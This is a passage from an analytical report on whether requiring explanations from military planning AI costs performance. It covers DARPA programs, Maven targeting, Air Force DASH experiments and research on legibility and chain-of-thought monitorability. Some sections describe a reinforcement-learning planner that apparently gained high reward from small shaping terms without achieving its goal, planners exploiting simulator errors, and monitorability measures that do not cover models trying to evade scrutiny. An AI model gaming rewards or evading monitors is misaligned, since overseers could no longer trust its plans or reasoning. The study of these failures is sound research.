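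The idea became a DARPA program called In the Moment, which the agency announced in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). It began with battlefield triage, deciding whom to treat first. Turek rejected building one attitude to risk into every system, because "commander's intent changes from scenario to scenario". *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) instead puts the desired attributes, such as high fairness or low risk aversion, into a language model's instructions.

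*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The unadjusted model treated the thief first. After researchers instructed it to give weight to what people deserve, it treated the other person first and cited that person's greater "moral merit".

McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical personnel in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The researchers measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions by AI systems that matched them to different degrees. Participants trusted the closer matches more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose which system to delegate to, participants picked the aligned one over the unadjusted one 85% of the time.

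These figures measure trust and delegation rather than results for patients. Turek (2024) defines trust for the program's purposes as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions. A commander might willingly delegate to a planner that shares the commander's blind spots, and a high alignment score would not reveal the mistake. So although In the Moment moves away from explanation, it doesn't supply the evidence of good outcomes that the medical argument requires.

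The work involved no campaign plans, and its second phase moved to cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). McVay and colleagues list helping with trade-offs between courses of action only as a possible subject for future research.

### Mathematical guarantees

DARPA has also sought stronger assurances than a test record. Older safety standards, DARPA notes, assume that a system stops learning once it is in service. To address this weakness, DARPA's Assured Autonomy program aimed to keep checking the safety of learning systems while they operated.

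A newer program, AI Quantified, aims to predict mathematically when a generative model will and won't have a given ability. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* page criticizes the common practice of testing AI systems with quizzes designed for people, because a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. The same problem could make a planner's exercise results unreliable. Some teams are developing theories that predict a model's outputs within proven bounds, and Kitware is building software to check the predictions on full-scale models. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes how those checks are designed but doesn't report any guarantees that have passed them.

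*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave. It also noted that a formal proof gives certainty only under specified assumptions. For example, a proof that a planner always obeys the load limit in its file would not protect a truck if that limit were wrong.

### A campaign happens once

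The medical analogy is weakest for a real campaign, which is where a commander most needs it. Thousands of patients can take the same drug in a trial, but a commander fights a particular campaign once, on ground and against forces that no exercise has fully reproduced. With so few comparable cases, the 3/n calculation shows almost nothing about how often a planning system will fail. An enemy, unlike an illness, can also study the tests and change its behavior in response.

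An enemy also has a reason to make the tests misleading. Suppose a planner has won 100 exercises against opponents who defended the bridges. An enemy who finds this out will defend something else, and those wins will be poor evidence of how the planner would perform against that enemy.

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. A truck's planner cannot compare its model with experience before its first delivery on a new road network. If the pursuer then stops chasing and waits in ambush at a place hard to escape, the model may not cover that behavior. Conlon and colleagues warn that a confidence report made before a long task can quickly go out of date.

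Defenders of testing can answer that the commander does not need to know how the planner would perform in many other campaigns. A plan is a list of actions, so a staff can check it for flaws without knowing where it came from. The staff can simulate the plan, and a red team (officers who play the enemy) can look for ways to defeat it.

The supply column shows what each kind of test adds. Suppose the enemy can wait at the ford or the bridge, and the simulator assumes, from past behavior, that it will be at the bridge 80% of the time. These are invented chances that the column gets through:

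| Plan | Enemy at ford | Enemy at bridge | Average in simulation | Red team's best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the ford | 40% | 95% | 84% | 40% |
| Repair and use the bridge | 95% | 60% | 67% | 60% |

The ford does better in the simulation, with an expected value of 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 95 = 84. But a red team that has read the plan will wait wherever the column is going, which makes the bridge the better choice. The commander now knows that the case for the ford depends on how likely the enemy is to guess the route, but still has to judge that likelihood.

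This reply answers much of the objection, because it replaces the planner's record with evidence about the plan itself. But a simulator is also a model, and if it uses the same file as the planner, it will use the same mistyped load limit, and the plan will pass every run. A planner that searches for the highest simulated score may also find plans that exploit the simulator's errors. The staff would do better with a simulator built by different people. A red team can also help by questioning the simulator's assumptions, though it can only try the attacks it thinks of.

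### Where the two sides agree

The red team's result is a kind of explanation because it shows the commander what the plan depends on, much as Johnson's Debrief did for a simulated pilot's decision. It does not show why the planner chose the ford, but it could help an officer who later hears that the enemy has moved. Testing a plan also requires some of the readability that Rudin wants in a model, because people must be able to read the simulator's assumptions to challenge them.

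Supporters of explanation also need tests. Charles River's team needed them to confirm the fault in its Amidar agent. Both sides want users to know where a system fails, and both accept that explanations help engineers repair it.

DARPA's CLARA program combines the two approaches. Grosof requires the teams' systems to produce readable proofs and to make correct decisions more reliably than conventionally built systems, including in unusual cases. One bidder asked whether the proofs would be enough to show that a system was strongly explainable to humans, or whether teams should plan to seek ethics approval for studies with people. DARPA replied in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that it did not expect teams other than the independent evaluators to need such approval.

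## What military planning systems show their users today

The proofs that DARPA wants from CLARA are still in development, but the US armed forces already use or test software that proposes targets, weapons and courses of action. Users may see the sources behind a claim, a score for each option, a simulation of the outcome or a written rationale. Staff can check a fact against its source and use a simulation to check whether a plan works under the simulator's assumptions. A score is a faithful reason for a ranking if the software sorted the options by it, but users can't tell from the number alone why one option scored higher. A written rationale comes closest to what DARPA asked for in 2016, but it may be plausible without reflecting how the software reached its recommendation.

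Secrecy makes these systems hard to assess. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) says that public technical details and evaluations of complete systems remain limited. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that public discussion has relied on mostly vague notions of how armed forces might use such software. Somebody may therefore have tested a system's explanations without publishing the results.

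### Targets and weapons in Maven

Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for AI-assisted targeting, and its chief contractor is the data company Palantir. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and perhaps 80,000 a year later, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision software searches satellite and drone images and draws a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst can confirm or correct the label. Once a user selects a target, another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Palantir also lists "deliberate planning" among Maven's functions, but the public demonstrations mostly show single strikes.

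In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Users can move easily from one sensor's view of a place to another's, so an analyst can check whether the object in the yellow box is really a truck. The analyst cannot see why the software labeled it as one.

The comparison of strike options is closer to an explanation, because it gives figures that a person might use to choose between assets. But the screen may omit the figure that determined the planner's choice. A similar screen for the 25-ton truck would list 20 minutes for the bridge road and 45 for the forest track. Without a column for the bridge's load limit, the planner's correct choice of the forest track would look like a mistake.

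Maven also includes language-model tools that answer questions about documents and act as assistants. A former chief technology officer of the project told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. CSIS describes no test of whether the reasons these tools give are faithful. Such a test might also need repeating when the underlying model changes, because results for one model's explanations may not hold for its replacement. Anthropic's Claude has been the underlying model, but after a contract dispute in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which obliged vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

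The best public evidence about Maven concerns productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with about 20. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigor. The exercise figures are better evidence of gains in speed and staffing than of rigor, since a smaller cell also has fewer people to question a recommendation.

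### The strikes on Iran

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

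The dispute bears on what users could check, though it does not settle what caused the strike. A display of sources can expose an outdated record if it includes the date and somebody has time to look. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, although many people work in parallel and can prepare targets in advance. Critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that misunderstandings about AI's part in the strikes have obscured the deeper question of how quickly armed forces are trading deliberation for speed.

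### Agents and language models for staffs

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, one of the flagship projects in its January strategy. Its software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The department promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but did not specify what reasons a commander would see beside each option, and an option can clearly state which target to strike, and with what, without explaining why.

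Using many agents also makes an explanation harder to check. If one agent discards a report as unreliable and another ranks the remaining targets, the second agent's explanation may be accurate but omit the decision that mattered. A defense intelligence security official outside the program told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and expected that governing all of them would be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*).

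Thunderforge is closer to campaign planning. It is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and it uses language models to support planning for a whole theater of war. The US commands for the Pacific and Europe are using it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a Breaking Defense item promoting an eBook by the vendor Scale AI, agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, while specialists need weeks to code one. The staff can then see how a plan might turn out, but somebody still has to check the scenario's assumptions before the result can count as a reason for the plan.

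According to the same item, planning teams in independent testing finished mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The item does not name the testers. A staff analyzes its mission before it develops courses of action, so the result doesn't show whether officers could understand or check a plan that the software proposed.

The Army's COA-GPT is a research testbed that uses a language model to draft courses of action. Much of the work concerns communication from people to the machine. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, Marathe, one of the researchers, considers it a major scientific hurdle to convey intent clearly to machines across a scattered team. Leaders can draw on a shared map instead of describing everything in words. The map might help an officer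 notice that the software has misinterpreted the order, but it would not show why the software chose one route over another.

The researchers run regular experiments with soldiers to find problems in how people and the software plan together. These experiments can improve the interface, but they don't test whether the reasons the software gives reflect how it produced its plan. COA-GPT would be convenient for such a test because researchers can replace a component without rebuilding the system.

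### Staff officers against software

The Air Force has published the most figures on machine-written courses of action. In its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams have about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The Air Force then compares planning with and without the tools on simulated problems. A related experiment, MASH, linked several tools.

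| Experiment | People using existing methods | With the new software | Quality of the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Baseline | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Error rates similar to people's; about 70% valid for one tool |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |
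| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | Analysis still under way after the event |

In DASH 1, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice.

The software in DASH 2 had to match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense calculated from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude's figures that it produced options 400 times as fast as people (*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Col. John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, gave DefenseScoop lower figures (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). He said the software made recommendations 16 times as fast as people and produced 30 times as many solutions.

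Claude also cautioned that not all the machine's plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the right sensor in particular weather. An explanation that named the sensor and the assumed weather could help an officer catch such a mistake, but a phrase like "best available aircraft" would not.

DASH 2 is also the clearest public example of software giving its users written reasons. The tools ranked the available weapons and often explained the ranking, which gave battle managers more confidence in their decisions. DefenseScoop reports no test of whether these explanations matched how the tools had produced the rankings. If the software overlooked the weather, a convincing explanation could make a battle manager less likely to notice.

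Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No battle manager could read 300 explanations in the time available, so the ranking determines which few options they consider. If 70% of the 300 were valid, 90 would be flawed. One company could have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90% with a single change to its algorithm. Such a pattern of errors is easier to find by testing many outputs than by reading the reasons for one.

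In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on broader problems, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. The Air Force judged whether each option was "viable and tactically valid". Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the result that attracted most attention, that 97% of the best tool's options met this standard, compared with 48% of people's. But this compares the best of several tools with people in general.

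The conditions also favored the software. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organizers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and people under stress forgot parts of it. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. The experiment used unclassified approximations of real performance data, and the organizers introduced weather effects by hand. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

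The result is still impressive, since unfamiliar problems and time pressure are common in war. It supports the argument for judging planners by their record, because the 97% was useful without an explanation. However, a commander with several workable plans still needs reasons to choose one.

Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part, was skeptical of the tools at first but came to trust them by working with them, much as Wood recommends for weapons. Nguyen described some of their outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a good starting point. An officer still has to find what is missing or wrong in such a plan, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the tools helped with that.

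MASH made the explanation problem harder by joining software from different companies. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* describes one tool that identified objects, another that matched forces to them, and a third that generated courses of action. The third tool's explanation could accurately describe how it worked, yet its course of action could still be wrong if the first tool had misidentified a civilian ship as a warship. A useful explanation would have to trace the decision back through all three tools.

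In another DASH experiment in 2026, software assessed each run as it happened and showed operators and vendors measurements of the planning process. The measurements can show whether a tool helps a crew work faster, but not why it recommended a particular option. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* that Ohlund wants to move towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer and require people to weigh trade-offs. The Air Force will then find it harder to score options as workable or not, and the reasons for choosing one will matter more.

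### Prototypes that simulate their plans

DARPA's SCEPTER program (Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency) also relies on simulation. Its software is meant to search for courses of action in fast, simplified simulations, and human experts then examine the promising ones in more detailed simulators that they already trust. This tests the plan but not any explanation of why the search settled on it.

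*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Military Academy that connects a combat simulator to TAK, a map and planning system that American forces already use. The leader of a small unit draws a route on the map, and the software copies the route and the units into the simulator and is meant to play the mission back. The leader can use the simulation to estimate how long the movement will take, at what range the squads will meet and how many soldiers might be hurt. However, these estimates come from a simplified version of combat in which soldiers cannot take cover in buildings, call for artillery or send scouts ahead.

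AGAMOTTO is also supposed to generate courses of action, which proved much harder. Corbett used reinforcement learning to train a squad of about ten simulated soldiers to destroy an enemy squad of similar size. Corbett limited training to six hours because small units often have no more time than that to plan. Five versions of the training finished in 2.6 to 3.8 hours, but none produced a successful plan. In four of them the squad killed nobody, and in the fifth it killed an average of one enemy per attempt.

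A leader who saw only the scores would have picked a plan that failed, which shows the risk of using numbers as reasons. The version with the highest average reward, 8.66, was one of those that killed nobody. Destroying the enemy squad was worth 5 points, plus 0.45 for each enemy killed, but the software also earned 0.002 for every decision that brought it closer to the enemy. Over thousands of decisions, those small rewards may have added up to more than the reward for destroying the squad. Corbett instead attributes the failure to training that settled too early on routes that were better than their close alternatives but not the best overall.

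Corbett proposes starting the training from the leader's own plan and letting the software improve it. The resulting plan would probably be more explicable, since it would resemble what the leader had in mind, but it might keep the leader's mistakes. Corbett has not yet tested this approach, and a study of whether AGAMOTTO saves leaders time and effort is still to come.

Another prototype from 2026, COA-Bench, makes its scoring fully readable. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, represent each course of action as a chain of actions with possible branches, and score it by the formula

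q = 0.5e − 0.3c − 0.2r

where e is effectiveness, c is cost and r is risk. Suppose one plan has e = 0.8, c = 0.5 and r = 0.5, and another has e = 0.7, c = 0.2 and r = 0.2. The first scores 0.15 and the second 0.25, so the second wins because its lower cost and risk outweigh its lower effectiveness. That is a faithful contrastive explanation of the ranking, but it is only as good as the formula. Vidra and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may reward plans that experts would reject.

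In simulations of 50 invented scenarios, including an air-defense mission and an evacuation, the friendly side won 92% of battles when the enemy had only one response and 82% when the enemy could choose the best of eight. A commander looking at a simulated success rate therefore needs to know how many responses the simulated enemy could choose from.

The researchers also found a fault in their own software, COA-Bench. Users could set how a scenario was framed, for example in the friendly side's favor, but the software stored the setting and never used it. When the researchers changed the framing, the plans stayed the same. If COA-Bench had written explanations, one that cited the framing would have looked reasonable but been false. This is the closest any of these projects comes to a published test of faithfulness, though COA-Bench does not explain itself in words.

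### Which reasons reach the commander

Current systems answer the questions on DARPA's 2017 chart unevenly.

| What the user needs to know | What current systems provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Why this option? | Written reasoning from some DASH tools; source images in Maven | Published evidence that the reasoning is faithful |
| Why not another? | Ranked lists; time, distance and fuel in Maven | The facts that would change the ranking |
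| When will it succeed or fail? | Test results from DASH; simulations in Thunderforge and AGAMOTTO | Results from conditions close to a real campaign |
| How can I correct it? | Correctable labels in Maven; map drawing in COA-GPT | Evidence that a correction changes the plan as intended |

American policy mostly demands less than this. It does call for testing, and the DASH results are an early example. Planning systems do least to meet the need to know the reason for each decision. Instead, they usually give officers sources to look up or a simulation to watch.

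These tools are fast enough for a staff to test the reasoning they give. In the 16 minutes that people needed for three courses of action in DASH 2, a staff could run the software 120 times, changing one fact each time as Johnson did with Debrief, and see whether the facts cited in its reasoning were the ones that changed its recommendation.

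## Whether requiring explanations costs performance

DARPA expected more explainable systems to perform worse. Its chart of machine-learning techniques places deep learning high on performance and low on explainability, decision trees the other way round, and most other techniques in between. But, as Rudin objected, the chart is not based on measurements. Gunning and Aha call it a "notional graph" and write only that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between performance and explainability. Turek still labeled it notional in 2021. The chart illustrates what DARPA believed when it designed the program and is not evidence for that belief.

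It also covers only the choice between kinds of model. A defense department that requires explanations could mean any of the following:

| Requirement | Effect on the plan | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Explain each plan afterwards | None | Time to produce and read the explanation |
| Use only planners that people can read | The planner may choose a different plan | Anything an unreadable planner would have done better |
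| Act only on plans that people accept | The staff rejects some plans | Good plans among those it rejects |

Explaining a plan by rerunning the planner with one fact changed each time takes time but doesn't change the original plan. Banning neural networks in planning software could reduce performance a great deal or not at all, depending on how good the readable planners are.

### The best plan in a smaller set

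A short argument seems to show that limiting the choice of plans can never help. Let P be all the available plans, R the plans that meet the requirement, and V(π) the chance that plan π succeeds. Every plan in R is also in P, so

max V(π) over R ≤ max V(π) over P

The best permitted plan can equal the best plan overall but cannot beat it, and the same is true of the fastest plan. Requiring the supply column to use the bridge lengthens its fastest plan from 12 hours to 13, and no rule about permitted routes could bring the time below 12.

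The argument is valid, but it compares the best plan in each set, and a planner may find neither. A planner that stops early may find a better plan when it searches the smaller set. Its scores may also be wrong. If the top-scoring plan exploits an error in the simulator, a rule that excludes that plan will lower the score but improve the result in the field.

Learned systems fit the argument least well, because training favors whatever does best on a limited set of examples. In the truck example, a rule about the hour fitted the examples as well as a rule about weight, and the policy learned the one about the hour. Allowing only rules about weight would have left fewer possible policies but produced a better one. However, rules about the hour are just as easy to read, and allowing only those would have guaranteed the fault. A restriction helps when whoever chooses it knows something about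 the task that the examples do not show.

Something similar can happen when language models learn from written solutions. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that, in experiments on grade-school math, valid steps in the training examples substantially improved accuracy on problems unlike those examples. Teaching the model to write concise steps also took relatively few concise examples. When every training example included unnecessary steps, only 40% of the model's own solutions avoided them, but about three quarters did once a tenth of the examples were concise. But on unfamiliar problems, the steps could look right without being a valid solution, so the accuracy gain did not guarantee a usable explanation.

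### Guided Zoom

The XAI program produced evidence that work on explanation can raise accuracy. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) corrected image classifiers' mistakes with a method for explaining the classifiers. The test images showed things that are easy to confuse, such as 200 species of bird or 100 variants of aircraft, for which a classifier often ranks the right answer second or third. On 120 breeds of dog, the right breed came first 86.9% of the time but was among the top five 98.9%.

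Guided Zoom looks again at the leading candidates:

1. The classifier lists its top three or five answers.
2. For each answer, the explanation method finds the patch of the image that most supports it. The software blacks out that patch and finds the next most important one, then does so once more.
3. A second network, which has studied patches from correctly classified images, rates how well each patch fits the answer.
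4. The software adds up the scores, giving the original prediction a weight of 0.4 and the three patches 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

In one case the classifier's first choice was a yellow-throated vireo, but the evidence fitted a yellow-breasted chat better, and the chat was correct. With the top three candidates, accuracy rose as follows:

| Images | Classifier alone | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
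| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 89.1% |

Turek's slides give slightly lower figures for dogs (88.3%) and aircraft (88.9%). A stronger classifier gained less, rising from 86.5% to 87.6% on birds.

Nobody in this experiment read an explanation. The improved system also contains a second network, so some of the gain may come from the additional computing. By the end of the program, its managers theorized more broadly that learning to produce explanations gives a system extra guidance about the world, though they conceded that this may not be true in all cases. Guided Zoom is evidence against the idea that explanation and accuracy must conflict, but it does not measure the effect of requiring explanations. It would also be hard to copy for campaign plans, because the second network learned from thousands of images with known answers, and no headquarters has thousands of campaign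 plans that it knows to be right.

### Control policies rewritten as decision trees

Learned control policies are closer to planning than work on bird photographs is, and researchers have measured the effect of replacing a neural network with a readable policy. They usually train the readable policy to imitate the network. The readable policy acts in a simulator, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation, and the software refits the readable policy to those actions and repeats the process. The result may be a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about quantities such as speed and position. Each path through the questions ends in a "leaf" that specifies an action.

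Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, produced about 40,000 simpler policies this way. These policies almost always matched the networks they imitated on basic control problems, but on average they did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. No type of policy offered the best balance of interpretability and performance on every task, and making a policy more interpretable sometimes improved its performance. On the Atari games, trees tended to beat small neural networks trained by the same method. But the software gave every policy the positions of the objects in the game instead of raw pixels, so part of the work of making the problem readable was already done.

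Individual tasks show how much the cost can vary. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report these average rewards, where higher is better:

| Simulated task | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Land a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Run like a cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walk on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |

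The decision tree scored 2% lower than the neural network it imitated at balancing a pole, and less than half as high at walking. It beat the network at landing a spacecraft, perhaps because the network had learned quirks of its training that the tree was too simple to copy. Ringer and Tokic think their limit of 1,024 leaves per tree probably caused the large losses. This is discouraging for anyone who wants readable policies, because that is already far more leaves than an officer could follow, and the harder tasks seem to need more.

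However, trees can sometimes shrink a lot. The pole-balancing tree could shrink to six leaves without losing performance. On a version of the landing task with continuous controls, cutting the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered the average reward from about 237 to 206, although results varied widely between attempts.

Both studies measured readability by a policy's size or running time, without having people read one. Their results suggest that Rudin's claim about accurate, interpretable models holds for simple control tasks but is doubtful for complicated ones, which are more like a military campaign. They don't show how a search planner with an explicit model would compare, because such a planner doesn't need to imitate a network.

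### The legibility tax

With language models, researchers can measure more directly how much requiring explanations lowers performance, by training one model only to be correct and another to be both correct and easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school math in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The model trained only for correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they became slower and less accurate as training went on. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

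To keep solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between two models. They trained a small "verifier" to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a larger "prover" to convince it, sometimes of right answers and sometimes of wrong ones. After several rounds, contractors could judge the prover's honest solutions as accurately as they could judge the original model's. The prover was also much more accurate than at the start, but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover at about 60% and the other model at about 80%, a gap researchers call the legibility tax.

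Kim and Lee almost eliminated the tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, a "translator", rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the same answer. In their own tests on 1,024 problems, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Learned only to be right | 57.0% |
| Learned to be right and checkable at once | 22.3% |
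| Learned to be right, with a separate translator | 56.9% |

Kim and Lee in effect replaced a requirement to solve problems readably with a requirement to explain the answer afterwards. The translator only has to preserve the final answer, so its steps may not be the ones the solver used. A planner with a translator might therefore give a staff a good plan and an easy-to-follow argument for it without revealing how the planner arrived at the plan. Kim and Lee also did not test human readers, and they used small models from 2023 and 2024. They suspect that part of the tax in the third row arose because that model could not reason before writing out its solution.

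### Reasoning that people can follow

A department might also require a language model's written reasoning to be readable. At a minimum, it would have to be in a language that the user knows, which would matter to a multinational headquarters. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested models in 11 languages. The models often reasoned in English or Chinese whatever the instructions said, so the researchers forced the issue by starting the reasoning with a sentence in the user's language. For one model with 32 billion parameters, the averages changed as follows:

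| Questions | Reasoning in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 46% → 98% | 26% → 17% |
| Graduate-level science | 42% → 97% | 40% → 33% |
| Grade-school math | 94% → 99% | 70% → 72% |

Performance dropped sharply on hard questions but did not drop on easy ones. Further training on as few as 100 examples made a smaller model more likely to use the right language, but accuracy still fell.

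A similar restriction can either lower or raise accuracy. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that stopping a model from switching into English while it worked in Chinese lowered its accuracy on one set of math problems by 5.6 percentage points, but raised it on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The model did better on the exam questions in Chinese but tended to switch to English anyway, so the restriction kept it in the language that worked better.

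Among unrestricted models, the most accurate tend to be somewhat harder to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, cut them off at various points and gave the fragments to much weaker models to finish. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, but the relationship was loose, with a correlation of −0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1. The most accurate model, at 81%, came 11th for helpfulness, while another that scored 70% came first. The researchers also used the weaker models in place of human readers, and an officer might find different things hard to follow.

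Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had a language model rate whether a person could follow each piece of reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on both without special training. Their developers may be able to keep much of this readability by avoiding training that damages it. However, high ratings do not show that the reasoning is faithful, and Emmons and colleagues warn that their measure does not replace testing models that try to evade scrutiny.

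### Networks built to be read

Developers can also try to make the network itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of their internal connections to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. One model used 12 components and 9 connections to predict whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One component detected the opening mark, another recorded its type, and a later one copied the type to the end.

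On simple tasks like this, the relevant circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall performance. For a model of a given size, removing more connections made it easier to read but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of active connections improved both readability and capability. Making models readable without losing performance therefore mainly requires more computing. Gao and colleagues call the models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists the extra computing as a drawback, along with the difficulty of keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of active connections.

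*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes another approach, which gives parts of the network fixed meanings from the start. It reports no loss of quality on ordinary text, but any loss in handling new combinations of familiar elements is still unmeasured. A campaign plan is largely such a combination, so a planning staff would want to know about that loss before any other.

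### The price of an explicable plan

If people must accept a plan before anyone acts on it, a planner can improve its chances by choosing an explicable plan, one close to what they expect. A search planner can calculate the price. The supply column's commander expects to load, cross the bridge and unload. The ford plan departs from this in three ways: it omits the bridge crossing, adds the ford crossing and adds an hour of sealing engines. The bridge plan departs only by adding a repair. If the planner charges a penalty of α hours for each departure, it compares

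12 + 3α for the ford with 13 + α for the bridge

and prefers the bridge once α is more than half an hour. The column then arrives an hour later than it could have, and that hour is the price of the more familiar plan.

Explaining would take less time in this case, because it takes a minute to tell the commander that the bridge is down. Sreedharan and colleagues write that a planner can either conform to people's expectations or change them by explaining, and they discuss how to balance the two. They also consider changing the environment. If engineers repaired the bridge before the operation, the plan that the commander expects would also be the fastest, at 8 hours.

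How much worse an explicable plan performs depends on how far the commander's beliefs are from the planner's model, so no single percentage applies to all plans. In war, such a plan may have another drawback, because the enemy may also expect the route that a staff expects.

### When the requirement pays for itself

A lower success rate for good plans can be worth accepting if explanations help people catch bad ones. Suppose 10% of a planner's plans are so flawed that they always fail, while the other 90% succeed 80% of the time. Without explanations, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.80 = 72%.

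Now suppose the department requires a more readable planner, whose sound plans succeed only 76% of the time. Its explanations let the staff catch a share r of the flawed plans and replace them with sound ones. The success rate becomes

0.76 × (0.9 + 0.1r)

If the staff catches nothing, the rate is 68.4%, and the requirement does harm. If it catches everything, the rate is 76%. The two planners have equal rates when 0.9 + 0.1r = 0.72/0.76, so the requirement raises the rate when r, the share the staff catches, is above about 47%.

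More generally, if a share f of plans is flawed and the requirement lowers the success of sound plans by a proportion k, it pays when

r > k(1 − f) / (f(1 − k))

Here k is 5%, since 76 is 5% less than 80. The threshold depends heavily on how often the planner makes fatal mistakes:

| Flawed plans | Share the staff must catch |
|---|---|
| 2% | Impossible, even if it catches them all |
| 5% | 100% |
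| 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 30% | 12% |
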